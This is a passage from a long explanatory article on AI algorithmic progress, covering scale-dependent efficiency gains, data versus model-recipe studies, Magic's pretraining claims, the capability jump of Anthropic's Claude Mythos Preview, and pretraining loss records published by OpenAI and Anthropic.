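The 1.9 is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. The exponents matter most, because the Transformer's is larger and so its loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. If we set the two curves equal and solve for the LSTM's compute, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate an advantage of 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

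Unlike the Transformer itself, the improvements since 2017 were not scale-dependent. A "retro" Transformer with four old components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's 0.093.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between parameters and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. The Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022 and recommended increasing both at about the same rate.

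With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives one with about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving rather than measuring it. They assumed the DeepMind scaling law was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's. Their formula gives a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. These figures are the potential saving. The actual saving is unknown because nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule. Later researchers traced the mistake in that rule partly to the small size of Kaplan's test models.

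### The total gain

The table below shows the MIT estimates extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute. Because the gains multiply, the last column assigns each one credit in proportion to its logarithm.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan proportions | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
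| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The total gain works out to 2.1 times a year, while the 22,000-fold figure implies 2.8 times a year and is 6.5 times larger overall. Better data, better tokenisation and many small inventions could make up the difference. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the researchers estimate that all the progress since 2012 may be worth only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that ten years of Moore's law gave.

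The exact numbers are not robust. The paper's first version put the total for the same period at 6,930-fold, twice the revised figure. The two exponents differ by only 0.026, and the researchers extrapolate this difference far beyond their data. When they varied the difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at a point they had measured, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

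Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation "heroic", since it covers about five orders of magnitude and the degree of scale-dependence might itself change with scale. The experiment may also understate how well a well-tuned LSTM scales, because thousands of people have spent years learning to train large Transformers and almost nobody has done this for LSTMs.

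The two big changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimated total. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the first version, put their share at 91% for the larger training runs of 2025.

The estimate may even be too low. The researchers treated mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by James Tillman, cites two studies that found larger gains that grew with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. A comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that other comparisons find smaller gains because they give both designs the same ratio of text to active parameters. Each design has its own best ratio, and using the same one for both puts the mixture-of-experts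 model at a disadvantage.

### Why the rate depends on the baseline

If a method's advantage grows with compute, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, keeping the recipe the same but multiplying compute by 4.1, the historical annual growth rate for notable models. Suppose also, as Gundlach and colleagues do, that this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale.

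The company buys more chips over the years but invents nothing. Its models are twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer every year, so the rate of progress measured against a Transformer is 0%. Measured against an LSTM, their advantage grows by about 63% a year. If the first model is 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, the next three are 163, 266 and 433 times as efficient.

Both calculations are correct. Comparing today's models with LSTMs is a reasonable way to measure how far the field has come since 2012. But a rival estimating how much cheaper training will be next year should use this year's recipe as the baseline, because a rate measured against LSTMs will make the estimate far too optimistic.

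Tillman estimates how much of the past rate of progress depended on growing compute. Using figures from the paper's first version, he gets a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did, but only a 155-fold gain if every training run stays at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so progress measured from just after its invention would be much slower still.

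### Seven recipes and seven datasets

The MIT experiments used the same training text throughout, so they could not show how much improvements in data had helped. Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data was the larger factor. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a collaborator, J. Han, tested his claim directly.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose an open model recipe and a public text dataset typical of the time. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP each, and some of them with five budgets between 10^17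 and 10^19 FLOP.

Patel and Han compared versions by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests. Comparing losses would have been misleading, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. To calculate a gain, they took the 2019 version's score at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which a newer version matched it.

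At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 data cut the necessary compute by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 a year, and the 2025 model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 a year. Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But together, the new data and recipe cut compute by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year, which is less than the 44 that multiplying the separate savings would give. In the MIT experiments, too, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains suggested.

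The results are more consistent than the headlines. Patel and Han's comparison starts two years after the Transformer appeared, so it leaves out the largest gain in the MIT total. Both groups found that changes to the model since then saved little compute at small scale.

### Why data may matter less in a large model

The largest of these runs used about a millionth of the compute behind a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less at DeepSeek's scale. Bad text wastes a small model's limited capacity, but a large model has room to spare. A large model also needs so much text that a strict filter would leave too little and force the developer to repeat the same pages many times. Tillman cites a paper with consistent results, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which filtering helped when compute was limited, but with enough compute it was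 best not to filter at all.

Medium-sized runs also provide some evidence that the advantage of good data does not vanish as soon as models grow. The MIT paper describes a large study of datasets that used 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP per model. Most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, but the makers of the best new collection reported a tenfold gain.

The choice of benchmark also affects the results. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes research papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks mostly consist of questions in ordinary English, and a model learns little about those from patents, so the result probably doesn't mean that The Pile is bad data. On a programming test, the models trained on The Pile might have done better than those trained on OpenWebText.

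Compute savings also understate what model research achieved. Many changes to the Transformer were meant to keep large training runs from failing, by preventing sudden spikes in the weight updates or reducing the memory that long texts need. These changes don't help small models that would train successfully anyway, but without them a developer might not be able to use 10^25 FLOP at all.

Patel and Han also did not test text written by other models, material commissioned from experts, or the tasks that companies build for RL. AI companies spend billions of dollars on such data, and Epoch AI thinks this data may explain why models kept improving in 2025 even though training compute grew little. Millidge attributes even RL's success partly to data, since RL needs a good base model.

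### Magic's pretraining recipe

Magic, a small American developer of coding models, reported a much larger gain at a much larger scale in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It said it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with less than a fiftieth of the training compute. DeepSeek used 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP and Magic used 1.58 × 10^23, about half of what GPT-3 took in 2020. Magic puts the cost of the run at about $500,000.

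Magic measured how well each model predicts text it hasn't seen, in bits per byte. This form of pretraining loss can fairly compare models that divide text into tokens differently. On private computer code, Magic's model and DeepSeek's both scored 0.202. Magic also trained four models of increasing size, fitted a scaling law to them, and used it to calculate how much more compute each competing model had used than Magic's method would need to reach the same score.

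| Text to predict | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 times | 31 times | 47 times |
| Recent research papers | 45 times | 41 times | 35 times |
| Solutions to maths problems | 127 times | 58 times | 15 times |

A larger run, which used 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $4 million, beat every available open base model on these measures. Magic calculates that matching this result with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

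Magic removed documents that resembled its training data and had another firm confirm the competing models' scores. It could not clean the competitors' training data, but any overlap there would help the competitors. However, Magic has not released its model, and all the figures for it come from the company.

The gain over DeepSeek also depends on the subject, and was 120-fold for computer science papers but 21-fold for mathematics papers. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, and gave low priority to local news, sport and facts about well-known people, so some of the efficiency comes from not learning things that DeepSeek's model learned. The results on maths solutions are harder to interpret because another model, Kimi K3, wrote the solutions, and a model trained on similar AI-written text would predict them more easily.

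DeepSeek's choice of model size explains little of the gap. It trained on about 675 tokens per active parameter, far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve. This would waste less than a quarter of the compute under the DeepMind scaling law.

The leading companies' closed models may be much closer to Magic's efficiency than DeepSeek is. Magic cites published results that imply Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. On private code, a gain of that size would reduce Magic's advantage from 31 times to about 9 times.

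Lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful product, as GPT-4.5 showed. In Magic's one short test of this, the larger model solved more than 90% of the 2026 AIME problems after RL that used about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. That is good evidence that the base model can learn to reason, though it is little evidence of how well the model would handle long programming jobs.

The $500,000 also excludes the cost of finding the recipe, which includes training earlier models, running experiments and paying salaries. Three earlier models that Magic lists used a total of 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 41 times as much as the run that matched DeepSeek and about two thirds of what DeepSeek used in total.

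### What followers can copy

An innovation that helps more at larger scale can greatly widen the gap between a leader and its followers, even if it is published. Suppose a new design's advantage grows as quickly as the Transformer's did, by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would get about a sixth of the leader's gain. The leader would go from 100 times ahead in effective compute to about 600 times ahead.

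The follower may also fail to notice a good idea. A method that is barely better than the old one in a small test could be far better in a large run, and some useful methods might look harmful at first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes an earlier academic project that lacked the compute to include a full mixture-of-experts model, a design that has since become one of the most important. Magic, by contrast, found that many tricks that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones.

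Better data and many small improvements are easier for a follower to obtain. Public text collections are free, and Patel and Han measured large gains at a scale a small laboratory can afford. Magic combined tens of changes to its data, model design, optimiser and training objective. But it could spend millions of dollars on a single run, and it describes itself as probably the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models. Its example shows that a company can compete in pretraining without 100,000 chips, but not that a university group could.

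Scale-dependence may affect the speed of catching up less than it first appears. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, read the MIT results as progress of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, growing fourfold a year, would lag by 15 months at the slower rate and 12 months at the faster one. If the follower couldn't buy more chips, the lag would be 5.7 years at the slower rate and 2.5 years at the faster one.

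### Do better algorithms pay off without more compute?

The leaders would face the same question if their supply of chips stopped growing. Some researchers expect that AI systems will soon do most AI research and could improve their own algorithms very quickly on existing chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. This might not work if the best algorithms need ever more compute to be useful.

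Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simple models. In the usual one, better methods and more compute are interchangeable:

capability = methods × compute

In the extreme scale-dependent version, methods only help up to the level of the compute available:

capability = min(methods, compute) × compute

Suppose compute is 100. Raising the quality of methods from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it to 200 adds nothing while compute stays at 100, but if compute also rises to 200, capability rises to 40,000. A company with fixed compute could therefore make several major discoveries and get no benefit from them until it had more chips.

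But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Only academics, who had no choice, had much reason to look for ways to get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. On this account, researchers would change direction if chips became scarce. Magic fits this rather well, since it says it focused on efficiency because it lacked chips. However, one company is thin evidence, and Magic increased its compute along the way.

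Tillman thinks scale-dependence could be a reason to expect either slower or faster progress in future. It makes past progress at fixed compute look slower, which suggests future progress will be slower too. But it also makes the past a worse guide, because each level of compute may open up its own set of inventions, and the set available at today's scale could be much richer than the one researchers had at 10^18 FLOP. He is more confident about policy. Limiting the size of training runs would hold back progress more than earlier estimates implied. Trying to slow research while compute keeps growing would probably fail, because larger runs make good methods easier to spot, to the point that even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

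In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, who also works at Forethought, accepts the objection but considers it minor. He argues that AI companies probably compare each new recipe with the one from a few months or a year before, not with LSTMs, and that compute grows only modestly over such a short period.

In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old recipe would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3 times. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company should use the 2026 recipe to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times. This correction, from 3.3 to 2.5, is far smaller than the difference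 between 21,400 and 155.

Davidson's argument depends on how much of a company's yearly gain remains at the old scale. Only the companies could measure that, and he asks them to publish it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper for the research organisation GovAI, suggests how much the answer matters. In its simulations with fixed compute and human labour, progress becomes self-sustaining 49% of the time, and the rate of efficiency gains contributes more to the uncertainty than any other factor.

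## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump attributed to a larger model

If some methods work better in larger training runs, a company can make an unusual advance by training a bigger model with methods it already has. Many observers think Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, two months after its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. It restricted access because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help, according to its *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February. The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic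 released Claude Fable 5.

### How large the jump was

Anthropic's best models had followed a nearly straight line on the AECI since 2024, and Mythos Preview scored well above it. To measure the change, Anthropic fitted two lines joined at a break and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

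The higher ratio depends almost entirely on one model and the date of its announcement. If Anthropic had waited another month to announce the same score, the later slope would have been about a third lower.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from this ratio, since two months at 4.3 times the usual pace equals 8.6 months of progress. Other calculations give smaller figures. The same article estimates scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's chart, and a gain of 8 points would take about six months at the old pace. Anthropic later placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, which puts the model five months ahead of that line. Adding the two months since Opus 4.6 gives about seven months of progress.

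All three estimates show a real jump by Anthropic's standards, but its size is uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to test the model properly. When Anthropic recalculated the index in June, Mythos Preview scored 158.9 (interval 156.2 to 162.8). Even the bottom of that interval is about three points above the old line.

The change in some skills looked much larger. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of trials, while Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, succeeded in 1.2%.

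A test like this can exaggerate a jump because one failed step ruins the whole attack. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 91.5% of the time completes 1.2% of its attacks, while one that gets each step right 99.3% of the time completes 70%.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. It found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The model's lead in finding flaws was less clear, because Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on looking for them.

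### The evidence for a larger model

Anthropic has never said how many parameters its Mythos models have. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count and architecture of the June versions among the details the company kept secret. The evidence that a larger model caused the jump is therefore indirect.

Leaked material described a new tier of Anthropic models, called Capybara, as larger and more capable than the Opus tier. Mythos Preview was rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, but nobody has confirmed this.

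Mythos Preview's higher price per token also suggests that it is a larger model than Opus 4.6. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the $5 and $25 it charged for Opus 4.6.

In *Claude Mythos #3* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that a larger model should be above the trend because it benefits from both its size and the usual improvements over time. In his view, the real break with the past was that Anthropic could again make its models larger, having worked out how to train one of that size usefully.

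Mowshowitz also gives a result that helps to rule out longer answers as the cause. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. Mythos Preview used 4.9 times fewer tokens, so at five times the price per token the two cost about the same. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, had needed long answers to beat its predecessors. BrowseComp is only one test, and a nearly saturated one, but the result fits a model that does more computation per token.

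### What Fable 5's price reveals

The release of Fable 5 made Mythos Preview's price much weaker evidence of its size. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 60% less than Mythos Preview nine weeks earlier. It also released Claude Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model with some safeguards removed, and told customers that it was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

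In December, Anthropic published the same pretraining loss, 0.250, for Mythos Preview and Fable 5. This suggests that they have the same or nearly the same base model. If so, they have the same number of active parameters and need about the same number of operations per token, so model size cannot explain why one cost two and a half times as much as the other.

Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to serve the model, or it may have accepted a lower profit margin. The high price in April may also have limited demand while chips were scarce. Anthropic was still short of capacity in June, when it intended to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity.

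Equal losses don't prove that the two models are the same size. A smaller model could reach 0.250 with better data or more training, though an exact match would then be something of a coincidence. No one can work out a parameter count from the loss alone, because the loss also depends on the training text and the method.

Fable 5 still costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.6, which is consistent with a larger model. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, suggests that the Mythos models have no more than twice as many active parameters as Opus 4.6. He doubts that Anthropic used more than four times the compute it had used for the earlier Opus 4. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute gives twice the parameters.

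That estimate is of active parameters, whereas the rumoured 10 trillion is presumably the total. The cost per token depends mostly on active parameters, so the price is weak evidence about the total.

Nesov independently estimates that the chips of 2026 could serve, at a reasonable speed, a model with about 10 trillion total parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active. This shows only that the rumour is plausible.

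### How much compute a very large model needs

A model with 10 trillion parameters sounds as if it must have taken an enormous amount of compute to train, but this does not follow. Suppose that 500 billion of the parameters are active for each token, and that the developer trains the model on 30 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is less than half of the 2 × 10^26 FLOP that Toby Ord's estimate implies for GPT-4.5. Putting all 10 trillion parameters into the formula would give 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times too high.

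Outside guesses for the actual training run are much higher than 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, speculated from Anthropic's overall chip supply that Mythos Preview took around 10^27 FLOP. Nesov's figure is 1.3 × 10^27. A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters would have to train on about 170 trillion tokens to use that much compute, nearly six times as many as in the example above.

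The example and Nesov's estimate describe models with the same total size, but their training compute differs 14-fold. A rival's ability to copy such a model depends on the compute, so even if the rumoured total parameter count is right, it is little help in predicting how long the lead should last.

The price isn't enough to work out the number of active parameters either. Suppose prices were proportional to active parameters and the Mythos models had 500 billion. Opus 4.6 would then have 100 billion based on the April price, but 250 billion based on the June price. Both figures can't be right, so at least one of those prices must reflect something besides the number of active parameters.

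### Opus 4.7 as a test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. The price stayed at $5 and $25, according to *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded the new model was weaker than Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the old AECI line, which is within the margin of error. Opus 4.8, released in May, was also on the line.

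| Model | Release in 2026 | Available to | Price per million tokens (read / written) | AECI compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Everyone | $5 / $25 | Part of the trend |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Selected partners | $25 / $125 | 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | Everyone | $5 / $25 | 1.0 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Everyone | $5 / $25 | On the line |
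| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Everyone (Fable 5), selected partners (Mythos 5) | $10 / $50 | About as far above as Mythos Preview |

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's ordinary score as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the line because of its size. If Anthropic had discovered a form of RL or fine-tuning that worked on any model, it would have had good reason to use it on Opus 4.7, its flagship product, and Opus 4.7 should then have been above the line too.

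The test does less to rule out other explanations. Opus 4.7 may use an older base model, and a company can't apply a better pretraining recipe to a model it has already pretrained. Its post-training may also have been nearly complete before Anthropic understood what had worked in Mythos Preview. And if the new method's benefit grows with model size, it would have helped the smaller model less.

Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the AECI, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview nine weeks earlier. That is about 14 points a year, close to the rate before the Mythos Preview jump. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the trend as "simply shifted up" by that jump. Either a single increase in model size or a single improvement in method would produce this pattern.

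In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, level with Mythos 5 and, by a rough calculation, five points above the old trend line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the first Opus-class model to beat the trend. Anthropic has not said whether it is larger than earlier Opus models. If it isn't, a smaller model matched Mythos Preview's level within fifteen weeks, perhaps by learning from the larger one. A larger model may have been the quickest way to reach that level, but not the only one.

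### Better methods, RL and a routine training run

Anthropic says it can confidently attribute the gains it identified to human research, and its explanation does not mention model size. It says it interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI models had not given them significant help. It keeps the details secret because they are "research-sensitive", although it told external reviewers more.

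A company would not normally describe buying more chips in this way, so some improvement in method was probably involved. Mowshowitz's interpretation, that the researchers learned how to train a model of this size, would reconcile the two accounts. A method that keeps large training runs from failing is useful mainly at large scale. The jump would then have required both the larger model and the new method, and giving either one a percentage of the credit would make little sense.

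RL probably contributed too. Anthropic says only that the model had "substantial post-training", which was true of its other recent models. RL tends to work better on a stronger base model, as DeepSeek and Cursor found, so a larger base could have increased the benefit of the same post-training. To separate the effects of model size and post-training, Anthropic would have to apply the old post-training to the new base model, or the new post-training to the old one, and publish the scores.

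Large gains in cybersecurity don't require RL aimed at hacking, so the cybersecurity results don't necessarily reflect such training. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, yet it produced 99 complete attacks in tests on the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, compared with two for Opus 4.8 and 132 for Mythos 5.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw no special breakthrough and considered Mythos Preview the product of a routine new pretraining run comparable to OpenAI's. Greenblatt expected a new generation of much more capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly because of larger or better pretraining runs. Under Nesov's estimate, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, could have used about as much compute as Mythos 5.

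Even a training run of 10^27 FLOP would be roughly on the long-term trend for the largest runs, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. On this explanation, size still caused the jump, but Anthropic had only reached the scale expected of a leading company from the trend in compute.

### Whether Anthropic's index flatters the model

The jump may also look larger on Anthropic's scale than it would on other scales. The AECI draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and a company tends to work on the skills it measures. Anthropic repeated the calculation with groups of benchmarks and models removed, and the slope ratio stayed fairly stable. But Anthropic acknowledges that a different, equally reasonable selection could raise or lower the model's score.

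The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was still above the trend of earlier Claude models, but not above the trend of the best models from all companies. Claude had usually been well behind OpenAI's models and was now narrowly ahead. Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Naam's chart has the wrong public score for at least one older model.

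Fable 5's public score of 162.5 was only half a point above the trend line for the whole field, which supports Naam's main conclusion. If Mythos Preview was 2.4 points weaker on this scale too, it would have scored about 160 in April, when the line was also at about 160.

Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but still thinks there was a jump. Earlier Claude models did worse on the ECI than on other measures of ability, and Mythos Preview presumably has the same weaknesses. If it reached the frontier despite them, he argues, Anthropic's progress had accelerated. The jump amounted to five months or more when measured against Anthropic's own record, but the frontier as a whole moved little faster than usual.

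### When rivals matched it

OpenAI was close almost from the start, releasing GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was available to ordinary customers, who could not yet use a Mythos model. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points on the ECI, or a little over three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks and Fable 5 passed 22.0%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5's safeguards had redirected some of the tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.5 was also slightly ahead on the tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 23.8% to 22.8%. By this measure, OpenAI had matched Anthropic's June model in April.

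In cybersecurity, the size of the jump depends on the version of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators found an early checkpoint about equal to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. The April version took over an entire simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model in Epoch AI's comparison succeeded at all. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the cybersecurity trend and Mythos Preview a further four or five months ahead, although the margins of error overlap.

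OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra clearly passed Fable 5's overall score. Epoch AI also ranked it above the updated Fable 5.1 before Anthropic replaced that model in November. OpenAI therefore passed Fable 5 within seven months of the restricted release and five months of the general one. For part of that time, few organisations could buy Anthropic's model, so its lead was of little use to the public.

Google was further behind, with its Gemini 3.1 Pro trailing even Opus 4.7 on several important benchmarks in April. Mowshowitz guessed at the time that OpenAI would develop abilities similar to Mythos Preview's within months, and Google a few months later. Meta's Muse Spark completed none of the attacks in a set of realistic hacking scenarios, where Mythos Preview had completed 29.2%.

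This order fits poorly with the view that hardware determines who can lead. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expected Google's own chips, which Anthropic also uses, to let those two companies serve larger models than OpenAI could. He thought OpenAI might not catch up in size until Nvidia's later systems arrived in 2028 or 2029. But OpenAI matched Fable 5's scores in 2026, so it either found a way to serve a model that large or didn't need one.

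The restricted release may also have slowed companies that rely on distillation. When Anthropic opened access to Fable 5, it added a filter that detects distillation attempts and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. Some open-weight models reached Fable 5's scores on public tests before the end of 2026, although Mowshowitz had guessed that open-weight models would need one to two years to reach similar abilities.

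## The pretraining loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

The argument that size caused the Mythos Preview jump relies on prices, rumours and guesses about chips, because companies keep their pretraining results secret. But on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a similar record going back to Claude 1. The same day Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave an upper limit for the compute behind most of the company's 2026 models.

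Pachocki wants AI companies to agree not to cross certain limits on pretraining loss until people can better understand and monitor how AI systems behave. Such limits only make sense if loss tracks capability, so the debate over the proposal quickly turned to what makes models capable.

### What each company measured

Pachocki describes a pretrained model as a compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it to bits per token. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 equals 1.31 bits per token. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, which equals 1.10 bits. A million tokens of code would take up 164 kilobytes with GPT-4 and 137 with Astra.

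OpenAI measured its losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Anthropic used its own data and units. According to Faisal, Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights.

One reason is that some text is easier to predict than other text. Another is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, each with a total loss of 270. The loss per token is 0.90 if one company's tokeniser splits the page into 300 tokens, and 0.75 if the other's splits it into 360. So Claude 1's loss of 0.313 does not mean that it predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

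Changing the units multiplies every loss in a series by the same number, so it doesn't affect how many times steeper the curve is in one year than in another. The choice of text can still affect the curve's shape, because a company's models may improve faster at predicting code than at predicting prose.

### OpenAI's curve

The table shows the main points in OpenAI's series. The approximate figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the two most recent figures come from 机器之心. The last column is e^(−loss), the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token.

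| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 4 to 10 times. The fit leaves out the internal model, whose loss is another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, a drop that would have taken more than a year at the earlier rate.

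Nearly all of the fall in loss before the bend came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. For almost three years after that, OpenAI's base models barely improved, apart from GPT-4.5, and the company made progress through reinforcement learning (RL) instead. The slope of 0.022 is therefore an average of one large step and a long pause.

Researchers keep finding better methods during such a pause, and a company that returns to pretraining can use all of them at once. Some of the steep fall in 2026 may be progress that OpenAI had put off. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.041 a year, twice the slope before the bend but a quarter of the slope after it.

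### What a scaling law would predict

A standard scaling law predicts that the fall in loss will slow down. The law has the form

loss = E + k / C^γ

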